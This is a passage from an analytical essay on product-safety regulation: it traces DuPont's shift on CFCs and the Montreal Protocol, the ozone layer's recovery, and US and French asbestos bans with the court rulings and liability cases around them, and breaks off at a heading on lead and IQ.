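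American producers lost about a fifth of the world market because of the ban, Maxwell and Briscoe estimate. European governments rejected the American approach, and companies such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain kept selling CFCs for spray cans. American plants had too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont's managers thought that activists had frightened the public into an unjustified ban. They had also learned that a rule binding only the United States would hurt DuPont but not its foreign rivals.

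In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the restrictions to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The Alliance was hardly needed, because scientific estimates of ozone depletion soon fell.

| Date | Predicted loss of ozone | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10% within 50 years, with production growing 9% a year | Rowland |
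| 1975 | 7–13% eventually, with releases at the 1972 rate | Rowland |
| By 1980 | 16% | National Academy of Sciences |
| 1982–83 | 2–4% | National Academy of Sciences |

Pressure to regulate CFCs eased as the estimates fell and the Reagan administration opposed wider regulation. DuPont's wish to wait was defensible in these years, because world production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983 and the latest assessment gave regulators less reason to worry in 1983 than in 1980. But an estimate that had fallen from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent in about three years could just as easily rise again.

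DuPont also stopped paying for research on substitutes. Its chemists had been looking for them since the mid-1970s, and in 1980 the company published a list of compounds that would suit some uses. The other compounds were too toxic, and those that worked cost more than CFCs. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". While CFCs stayed on sale, nobody had a reason to develop a replacement, and the lack of one made any restriction look very costly. A rule that requires proof of harm before restricting a product discourages work on substitutes in this way even when the manufacturer is acting in good faith.

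### The ozone hole and the letter of 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Researchers had expected a smaller, slower decline over decades. They disagreed about whether the cause was chlorine or a natural process such as a change in the winds, so the ozone hole was at first weak evidence against CFCs. But it showed that the models behind the reassuring estimates of 1982 and 1983 lacked something important, and it alarmed the public more than any gradual trend had. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

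The growth in CFC production mattered at least as much at DuPont. Industry figures showed that demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the demand lost from spray cans, and the company expected production to keep growing by several percent a year indefinitely. In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of the Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, reran the models with rising production, using assumptions close to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Almost every scenario ended in a significant loss of ozone. Steed and McFarland concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

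DuPont explained its new position in a letter of 26 September 1986, signed by Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division. Glas wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, and that models predicted no significant change for at least several decades. He saw no immediate hazard at current levels of emissions. But the company had earlier assumed that scientists would settle the question fairly quickly, before any damage was done, and now thought this might take decades. He concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" while research continued, because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth.

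In 1975 DuPont had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait, but now it accepted limits on the growth of CFC production despite the uncertainty, a position close to the weak form of the precautionary principle. It still wanted evidence of harm before accepting a cut in the amount the world already made.

Glas added two conditions that help explain the change. He asked for an international agreement under the United Nations, since "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". He also wrote that substitutes could reach the market in volume in roughly five years if regulation or the market provided the incentive, which neither had yet done. Greenpeace's account omits this letter and goes from the Alliance's objections in 1986 straight to DuPont's testimony in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The testimony was consistent with the letter,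 because DuPont was by then arguing for a treaty and against a separate American law.

### What negotiators did not know in Montreal

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted to end production within a decade, and DuPont would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont supported the protocol, partly because American officials could assure it that the treaty gave European producers no advantage.

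The negotiators still did not know what caused the Antarctic hole. An American-led expedition was flying instruments through it as they met, but its results came too late for the treaty. The aircraft found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, the expedition had found by its end in October that chlorine compounds were the main cause, and a scientific conference confirmed this in November.

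There was also no accepted measurement of ozone loss anywhere else, so the case for a worldwide cut still rested on models. These were rough. Haas (1992) reports in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and that most models included 150 or fewer of them. The results also depended heavily on guesses about the market. The projected effects on public health were 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent. Nobody had finished testing the substitutes for toxicity either.

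The signatories had a well-understood mechanism, models that agreed on the direction of the effect, and an alarming ozone hole whose cause was disputed. Kehoe's standard, which required an actual hazard, would have forced them to wait. They instead accepted a significant risk as enough, much as the D.C. Circuit had done for lead, and limited the consequences of being wrong by cutting production in stages. Unlike Kehoe's offer, the protocol also provided for regular reviews of the science, so governments could tighten or relax it later.

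### From refusal to phase-out in 20 days

On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, wrote to DuPont asking it to honour its pledge. They could cite the Antarctic results, which were then about four months old.

Heckert refused on 4 March. In the extract that Greenpeace reprints, he stood by the 1975 commitment but wrote that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change". That last claim was hard to defend for the Antarctic after the expedition. Heckert may have meant the ozone layer over populated areas, since the 1975 commitment concerned a health hazard and a hole over an almost empty continent was not obviously a hazard to health.

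On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, with losses of up to 6 percent in winter. Models had projected such losses only well in the future, and in 1982 and 1983 the Academy had estimated a long-run loss of 2 to 4 percent. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed recommended that DuPont cut back production, arguing that only an almost complete end to CFCs would restore the stratosphere.

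On 24 March, nine days after the report and 20 days after his refusal, Heckert wrote to the senators again. DuPont would make "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* (1988), but he gave no date. The next day the newspaper reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that DuPont's CFCs earned it $600 million a year and made up about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had calculated that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if countries carried out the Montreal cuts in half the planned time. It hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years. In a later article, *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas gave the turn of the century as the date for ending production.

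The panel's figures did imply a health hazard. Experts estimated at the time that each percentage point of lost ozone would cause 5 to 7 percent more skin cancer. A loss of 1.7 to 3 percent therefore means about 9 percent (1.7 × 5) to 21 percent (3 × 7) more skin cancer, if the loss lasts long enough for the cancers to develop. The cause was less certain. The newspaper reported that CFCs were "probably" responsible, and Maxwell and Briscoe call the northern losses unexplained at that point. DuPont acted even though the panel did not supply an exact measure of how much CFCs contributed, which Heckert, its chairman, had demanded three weeks before.

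### New science, new profits and the fear of an American ban

DuPont said it had followed the science. Heckert recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision during the week the company made it. Haas also gives scientists much of the credit. From more than 35 interviews, he concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials shaped the rules, mainly by influencing the US government and DuPont.

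The dates support this for March 1988. The expected profits from substitutes and the threat of regulation were much the same on 4 March as on 24 March, and the main change between those dates was the panel's report. DuPont also probably could not have kept McFarland while continuing to dispute a finding he had helped to write.

The science explains DuPont's change of position in 1986 less well. In its letter that September, the company cited no evidence of damage and stressed how little anyone knew. McFarland and Steed's projections were new to DuPont, but it had heard the basic warning before. By 1980 the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone, and DuPont had responded by helping to found a lobby. The company also did not change its position in the autumn of 1987, when the aircraft results linked chlorine to the ozone hole. Evidence seems to have changed DuPont's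 mind only when other conditions were right.

Maxwell and Briscoe think the most important of these was money. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, and large customers got steep discounts. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. They would be harder to make, so only a few large companies could compete. Buyers would object to the higher price less than one might expect, because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But the substitutes had no market, and only governments could create one, by restricting CFCs.

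DuPont hoped that hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that do less damage to ozone, would meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs. If it replaced 40 percent of its own CFC sales volume with HCFCs at 5 to 10 times the price, annual revenue from these sales would rise from $600 million to roughly $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The effect on profit would depend on production costs, which were also much higher for HCFCs. Greenpeace quotes Glas as seeing "tremendous market potential" in the coming restrictions. It also quotes Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, as saying that companies supported the treaty because their CFC patents had run out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

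Profit does not easily explain the timing of DuPont's reversal. DuPont knew of the substitutes, and of its poor margins on CFCs, by about 1980. If it had only been waiting for regulation to create a new market, it should have welcomed the EPA's plan that year, but it fought the plan and then shelved the substitutes. Expected profit also cannot explain why Heckert refused to phase out CFCs on 4 March 1988 and agreed on 24 March. Bedsole said that nobody discussed money that week, which is consistent with Maxwell and Briscoe's view that the company had settled the commercial question in 1986 and so had no need to reopen it.

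The profits were also uncertain. Electronics companies had used the most profitable type, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water or to methods that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs in 1990 and set limits on HCFCs. DuPont could not have known this in 1986, so these events are little evidence of its motives, but they are evidence that the treaty was not a safe way to make money.

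The threat of a separate American ban explains the part of DuPont's reversal that the profit motive does not. The aerosol ban had cost DuPont sales in the United States while European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. In 1980 the EPA was again proposing rules for the United States alone. That threat had faded by 1982 but returned in 1986, when EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. A treaty would also bind the Europeans and would probably be milder. Two Senate bills in 1987 kept up the pressure, and the American negotiator Richard Benedick told Congress that they had helped him get a strong agreement.

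But fear of regulation does not explain why DuPont went beyond the Montreal Protocol after the Senate approved it in March 1988. The company could have defended the treaty's 50 percent cut as the law. However, bills to go further were pending, and the senators' letter embarrassed DuPont, which was proud of its environmental reputation. DuPont denied that the letter had any effect, but when its officials toured the Senate on 24 March to present the new policy, they did not visit Stafford, who had instigated the letter. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont also expected the panel's findings to bring stricter rules soon, and its vice-president for external affairs wanted the credit for moving first.

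There is much less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. Maxwell and Briscoe do not list lawsuits among its motives, and a person with skin cancer could hardly prove that it came from thinner ozone, let alone from one company's CFCs. Liability was a far greater danger for asbestos makers.

The two shifts most plausibly had different causes. In 1986 the prospect of an American ban made a treaty attractive to DuPont, substitutes made it affordable, and the new projections gave the company a respectable reason to ask for one. In 1988 the measured ozone losses determined the timing, and DuPont could respond within days because it had already begun to leave the business. Mike Harris of ICI, a rival, likewise thought it had been "quite clear" that fully halogenated CFCs would eventually disappear, and did not regard the announcement as a major shift.

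If this is right, the 1975 pledge contributed to the reversal but did not cause it alone. It gave three senators a commitment to hold the company to, and it made the refusal of 4 March awkward. Had the same measurements appeared in 1980, when there was no treaty and DuPont had no customers for substitutes, the company might well have been slower to accept them as the "reputable evidence" its advertisement had asked for. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, asks students why the company did not use science, innovation and cooperation with government in the early 1970s, when researchers uncovered the damage. This slightly overstates what was known, since Molina and Rowland published in 1974 and nobody had measured any damage then. The better question is why DuPont stopped developing its candidate substitutes in the early 1980s.

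DuPont had once stressed the uncertainties in the evidence, but after it committed itself, it used new findings to press for faster regulation. In 1991 its executives took the latest results from the Arctic to the head of the EPA and urged the agency to move faster. Governments meeting in London had agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund for developing countries. President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995.

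### The recovery of the ozone layer

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the CFCs released before the phase-out last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since about 2000, relative to the levels before the hole appeared. It cites the 2022 international scientific assessment, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next assessment's executive summary as published and the full report as due at the end of 2026.

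Single years are a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusually strong polar winds enlarged it. If the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the hole would have been 1 million to 2 million square miles larger. Natural swings, which hid the early decline in ozone from researchers in 1975, now hide part of the recovery.

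The phase-out also has a gap. The Ozone Secretariat said at the treaty meeting of November 2026 that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out, but the treaty does not restrict those that factories use up as raw material for other products. Negotiators had assumed that only about 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape and that their use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found both assumptions wrong. According to their figures, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes. At current rates, these emissions would delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without the delay, the study's recovery date would be 2066, whereas the 2022 assessment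 gave 2040. The two must therefore measure recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date. Producers could use the exemption without showing that their emissions were as low as the negotiators had assumed.

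## Asbestos: a ban struck down, and liability after the harm

When the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, hardly anyone still denied that asbestos kills. A federal appeals court struck the ban down in 1991. The court accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but ruled that the EPA also had to show that milder restrictions would fail and that the ban was worth its cost, and that it had shown neither.

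### The benzene decision

The Supreme Court had already raised the standard of proof for another agency in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The case concerned benzene, which can cause leukaemia and had competed with TEL as an antiknock agent in the 1920s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, had cut the exposure limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, which in effect put the burden of proof on employers. It then set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

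Five justices rejected the new limit, though they did not agree on a single opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of them that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers with a "significant risk", and it had made no such finding. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from breathing gasoline vapour significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

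"Significant risk" was a lenient standard in the lead case, where the companies wanted proof of actual harm, but a strict one for benzene, where OSHA wanted to act without having to show that much. OSHA then calculated the risk. In 1987 it estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it again set the limit at 1 part per million. The evidence had supported this stricter limit, but workers waited seven more years for it.

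### What TSCA required

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required EPA review of new chemicals but let tens of thousands of existing ones, including asbestos, stay on the market without any safety testing (Rothschild, 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). The default for existing chemicals was therefore the same as under the Kehoe rule. To restrict one, the EPA had to find a "reasonable basis to conclude" that it presented an unreasonable risk, and then control that risk "using the least burdensome requirements".

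TSCA did not define "unreasonable". Courts had interpreted the word in similar statutes by borrowing a test from accident law, under which a risk is unreasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of preventing the harm, P is its probability and L is the size of the loss. Judge Wright's test in the lead case had compared probability times severity with a constant, which TSCA in effect replaced with the cost of the restriction. A costly restriction therefore needed a larger or more probable harm to justify it, even when nobody doubted that the harm was real.

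TSCA also required courts to set aside a rule that lacked "substantial evidence" in the record. An agency can meet this standard without having the weight of the evidence on its side, but the standard allows judges to examine the agency's reasoning more closely than the usual test of whether a rule is arbitrary.

### The ban of 1989

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case for restricting existing chemicals and announced its plans in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. Progress was slow, partly because the White House's Office of Management and Budget disagreed with the EPA over whether OSHA should regulate asbestos instead. The EPA proposed several forms of ban in 1986 and issued its final rule in July 1989, by which time the record was 45,000 pages long.

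The rule banned almost all uses of asbestos in three stages. The ban applied to flooring, roofing felt, clothing and any new uses from 1990, to many brakes and other friction products from 1993, and to pipe, shingles, coatings and the remaining brakes from 1996. The EPA exempted a few uses that had no substitute, such as rocket engines, and manufacturers could apply for temporary waivers.

The agency estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is an average of $2.2 million (450 ÷ 202) to $5.4 million (800 ÷ 148) per life. The cost per life varied widely between products, which became important in court.

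### Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA

Asbestos companies called the ban the "death penalty alternative" and challenged it in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Jerry Smith wrote for a unanimous panel and accepted much of the EPA's case. He agreed that the agency could treat all types of asbestos as similarly dangerous, use TSCA instead of leaving the problem to OSHA, and ban products that nobody had invented yet. He objected mainly to how the EPA had justified the ban.

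TSCA listed seven kinds of restriction, from a complete ban down to notifying customers of the risk. The EPA had compared only a world without further regulation and a world without asbestos. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. Smith wrote that the agency should have started with the least burdensome option, estimated its costs and benefits, and moved to a harsher one only if it was inadequate. If R* is the acceptable level of risk and Rᵢ is the risk that remains under option i, a ban could stand only if

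R(ban) ≤ R* and Rᵢ > R* for every less burdensome option i.

Neither Congress nor the court gave a value for R*. The EPA argued that no level of asbestos exposure was known to be safe, so anything short of a ban would leave some risk. Smith answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk. This test was difficult for the agency to meet, because it had to estimate the cost of every milder option, while a challenger could win by pointing to one the agency had missed. But the EPA had also given the court little evidence. It had refused to compare the ban with workplaces that used the best available dust controls, although manufacturers said that stricter controls could cut exposure from friction products by as much as 90 percent.

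The court also criticised how the EPA counted lives. Economists usually discount future costs, because a dollar spent later is less of a burden than a dollar spent today. Smith held that if the EPA discounted costs, it had to discount lives too. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life saved in 30 years counts as

1 ÷ 1.03³⁰ = 0.41 of a life saved today.

The EPA had discounted the ban's benefits from the year a worker breathed the dust, and the court wanted it to discount them from the year the disease appeared. The long delay between exposure and disease, which had already made asbestos deaths hard to prove, would then also reduce the calculated benefit of preventing them. For a cancer that takes 30 years to develop, the reduction would be more than half.

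The court also criticized the EPA for counting only the lives saved over 13 years, though a longer period would have increased the estimated benefits. The EPA listed the rest as "unquantified benefits" and used them to defend the most expensive parts of the ban. Smith pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the period ended. He accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but not that an agency could choose a short period and then rely on whatever fell outside it.

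The court used the EPA's own estimates to show what this meant for particular products.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban (millions of dollars) | Cost per life saved (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

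Smith observed in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen people over the same 13 years, about twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

Almost 80 percent of the estimated benefit for gaskets came from exposures that the EPA had inferred from similar kinds of work rather than measured. The EPA adopted this method after the hearings closed, so manufacturers had no chance to question it. The agency assumed that more than 50,000 workers handled gaskets, up from 768 in an earlier estimate.

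The safety of substitutes was the most serious issue for the parts of the ban expected to save the most lives. Brakes and other friction products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit, at a comparatively low cost per life saved, and Smith said he would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban. New cars already had safe brakes without asbestos. But older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and a study the EPA had commissioned raised doubts about whether asbestos-free replacement parts would stop them as well. The EPA had not estimated how many people might die in any resulting crashes.

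The likely replacements for asbestos pipe were ductile iron and PVC plastic, and the EPA conceded that making either might carry a cancer risk similar to making asbestos pipe. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year. Smith compared this with the fraction of a life that the pipe ban would save each year. The comparison was unfair, because the 20 deaths came from the whole PVC industry and the ban would have increased PVC production only somewhat. Still, the EPA had not estimated the increase, so it could not show that the ban would save lives on balance.

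The court required the EPA to evaluate a substitute for asbestos only after an interested party had produced credible evidence that the substitute was dangerous. This was a sensible division of the work, because manufacturers had a strong incentive to find such evidence. It was not sensible to make the EPA alone estimate the cost of every option milder than a ban.

### Whether the law or the agency was at fault

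In the law-review note *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation. The argument rests on opportunity cost. Some air-pollution rules saved lives for about $1 million each, so spending $70 million to save one life by banning asbestos shingles might mean failing to save dozens of others. Nakayama also argued that a regulator who ignores the dangers of substitutes may increase the total number of deaths.

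Nakayama conceded that the court had given almost no guidance on how much was reasonable to spend per life saved, and proposed an upper limit. The US economy produced about $5 trillion a year, and perhaps 100,000 people died annually from their work, so about one worker died for every $50 million of output. A rule that costs more than $50 million per life saved might cause as many deaths as it prevents. This is a rough average, and estimates of work-related deaths ranged from 10,000 to 210,000. Even so, the bans on gaskets and paper products cost far less than the limit per life saved. Nakayama's argument is a strong reason not to ban shingles and perhaps pipe, but it does not justify striking down the whole rule.

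Many critics blamed the statute. Senator Max Baucus complained in 2009 that a ten-year analysis had not been enough to ban a substance as well understood as asbestos, and some EPA staff and environmental groups concluded that no agency could satisfy TSCA's cost-benefit requirement. Rothschild disputes this. Using internal EPA documents, she found that the agency had refused to quantify many of the ban's health benefits or put a dollar value on them, and that it could have justified the ban with information it already had.

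The opinion supports Rothschild on costs and benefits, since Smith criticised the EPA for leaving out benefits that would have helped its case. But better figures alone would not have saved the rule, because the EPA would also have had to estimate the effects of labels, workplace limits and partial bans for each product. This takes more work the more uses a chemical has. The EPA made mistakes, and TSCA gave the agency's opponents many chances to exploit them.

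The EPA never reissued the ban, and it did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of TSCA until Congress changed the law 25 years later. Even before the asbestos ruling, it had issued only four rules under TSCA to reduce exposure to chemicals.

### The 2016 amendments and the chrysotile rule

By the 2010s, US states had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals, and the industry wanted uniform federal rules. Congress amended TSCA in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, although it still considers cost when it chooses a restriction. Congress also removed the words "least burdensome" and required the agency to review chemicals already in use. In return, Democrats accepted wider limits on state regulation. Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain, because the EPA would still have trouble measuring health benefits under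 any legal test.

The EPA used its new powers in March 2024 to ban the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. These were mainly diaphragms for making chlorine, sheet gaskets, and brake parts. The rule doesn't cover asbestos already in buildings. In 2025 the agency considered rewriting the rule, which might have taken two and a half years, but abandoned the idea in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

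Chemical manufacturers challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, invoking the 1991 ruling and its "least burdensome" test in their briefs (Gelman, 2025, *Asbestos Ban Under Fire*). A steelworkers' union and several health groups also sued, arguing that the ban did not go far enough. In May 2026 the manufacturers stopped contesting the EPA's assessment of the risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026), they did so because the affected companies were already complying with a requirement based on that assessment and a win would no longer help them. At the hearing in June, a government lawyer said that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when the agency could ever ban a chemical, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups that had sued.

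The Fifth Circuit never answered that question. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, it dismissed every challenge because no petitioner had properly shown standing, the right to bring the case. The manufacturers' associations had not shown which members the ban would injure. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the firefighters had cited data showing that they develop mesothelioma at twice the general rate, but the judges considered their claim of increased risk too conjectural. The ban therefore remains in force with its gaps unchanged.

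A ruling two months earlier suggests that the EPA might have lost if the judges had reached the merits. On 15 September another panel of the same court struck down a 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. In 2020 the EPA had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The 2024 rule rested instead on a single finding for the chemical as a whole. It banned 40 uses and limited workers' exposure in the other 13 to an average of 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with OSHA's limit of 25.

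The court held that the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk for each use and could restrict that use only as far as necessary to remove the risk. In *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, Jones (2026) reports that the judges also found no adequate evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. The EPA no longer has to prove that its remedy is the least burdensome, but in the Fifth Circuit it must still justify the extent of each restriction. Rothschild was largely right to warn that the old problems would return.

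Courts can also require substantial evidence for a decision not to regulate. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sent a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE back to the EPA because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated.

### France's ban at the World Trade Organization

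France banned asbestos from the start of 1997. Canada, a major exporter of chrysotile asbestos, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that careful handling would make the product safe enough. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ban, reasoning that a country may choose its own level of health protection. France wanted to stop the spread of asbestos disease altogether, so it did not have to accept controlled use, which would leave some of the risk in place. It also did not have to quantify the risk.

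The Appellate Body added that a government need not follow the majority of scientists, and may rely in good faith on a "divergent" opinion from "qualified and respected" sources. France hardly needed this rule, because all four experts the WTO consulted agreed that chrysotile was dangerous. The rule matters more for newer hazards, where the first researchers to warn of them may be outnumbered.

France and the EPA both bore a burden of proof. France had to show that its ban was necessary to protect health, but it could decide how much risk to tolerate, which made necessity much easier to show. The EPA had to work with a limit that Congress had left undefined and that judges then interpreted. The difference arose partly because the WTO was judging whether a sovereign country had broken trade rules, while the Fifth Circuit was judging whether an agency had followed Congress's instructions.

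### Borel and the duty to test

While regulators struggled to ban asbestos, courts were already making manufacturers pay for the harm. The Fifth Circuit itself had set the precedent in 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products*. Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas and Louisiana from 1936 to 1969. He developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, sued 11 manufacturers, and died in 1970 before the trial. The jury set the damages at $79,436.

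The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until Selikoff published his studies in the 1960s. Judge John Minor Wisdom answered that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its own product. It must keep up with the research and do its own tests, in proportion to the danger, rather than wait for others to warn of it. None of the companies had tested how their products affected the workers who used them. Johns-Manville had printed a caution in 1964, but the wording did not suggest that the dust could kill.

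This duty reversed a central part of the Kehoe rule, since a company could no longer defend itself by citing a lack of evidence if it had failed to do the research. The court also eased the burden of proving causation. Borel had worked with many brands, and nobody could say which fibres had caused his disease. The court let the jury hold each manufacturer liable for the whole harm if its product had been a substantial cause. In 1982 New Jersey's highest court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, holding companies liable for failing to warn even if nobody could have discovered the danger at the time.

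Borel's widow won without the Simpson letters, which lawyers obtained only in 1977, because published medical research was enough to show what the companies should have known. The internal documents showed what executives had actually known, which exposed their companies to punitive damages. In a 1949 report, for example, a Johns-Manville physician recommended not telling workers whose X-rays showed early asbestosis as long as they were not disabled. In 1981 and the first half of 1982, juries awarded punitive damages against Johns-Manville in ten cases, averaging about $600,000.

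### What the victims recovered

In August 1982 the company, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy. It was solvent, with more than $1 billion in net assets, but it faced 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. The filing halted the lawsuits. A trust funded largely with the company's shares and future payments began to compensate victims six years after the filing, but it ran short of cash within about two years. In 1995 it started paying 10 percent of the value of each claim, and in 2001 it cut this to 5 percent. Under its 2002 schedule, a typical mesothelioma claim was worth $350,000, so the victim received $17,500. Many victims also collected from other companies.

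Courts and companies had underestimated the number of claims. In 1986 a federal appeals court counted more than 30,000 and expected another 180,000 by 2010. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, later estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by 2002, and that companies and their insurers had spent $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 percent of this after legal costs, an average of roughly $40,000 each (70 billion × 0.42 ÷ 730,000). Most claimants did not have cancer, and people with mesothelioma usually received much more.

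Liability corrected one unfairness in Kehoe's 1925 offer, which did not oblige Ethyl to pay for harm done before anyone proved it. But it came too late to prevent most of the exposure. A worker generally had to be ill before he could sue, and the illness took decades to appear. Most workers could not sue their own employers, because workers' compensation laws gave them fixed benefits instead, often with deadlines that passed before they fell ill. Gelman notes that federal courts still do not treat an increased risk of asbestos disease as an injury. New Jersey's compensation law also requires an actual disease.

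The delay also weakened the deterrent. Suppose a manager in 1936 had foreseen the $79,436 that a jury would award Borel's family in 1971. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that award was worth about $14,400 in 1936. If only one victim in ten sued and won, the expected cost fell to about $1,440 per victim. Keeping the hazard quiet reduced the expected cost further by making lawsuits less likely. The managers responsible would have retired long before the company had to pay, and bankruptcy then limited how much it paid.

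Liability was more effective once the lawsuits began. US consumption of asbestos peaked in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, and had fallen by more than 90 percent by 1990. Workplace limits and publicity contributed, but fear of lawsuits gave manufacturers a strong reason to find substitutes. By the time the EPA calculated the benefits of its ban, companies had given up most of the uses that a ban in the 1960s would have stopped.

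## What waiting cost and what false alarms cost

Whether a manufacturer should have to show that a product is safe before selling it depends partly on how much harm comes from allowing dangerous products and how much benefit is lost by restricting safe ones. Researchers have estimated the harm from lead, asbestos and CFCs in some detail. The benefits lost to needless restrictions are harder to estimate, because there is little data on the good a product would have done if it had been sold.

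### IQ points lost to lead

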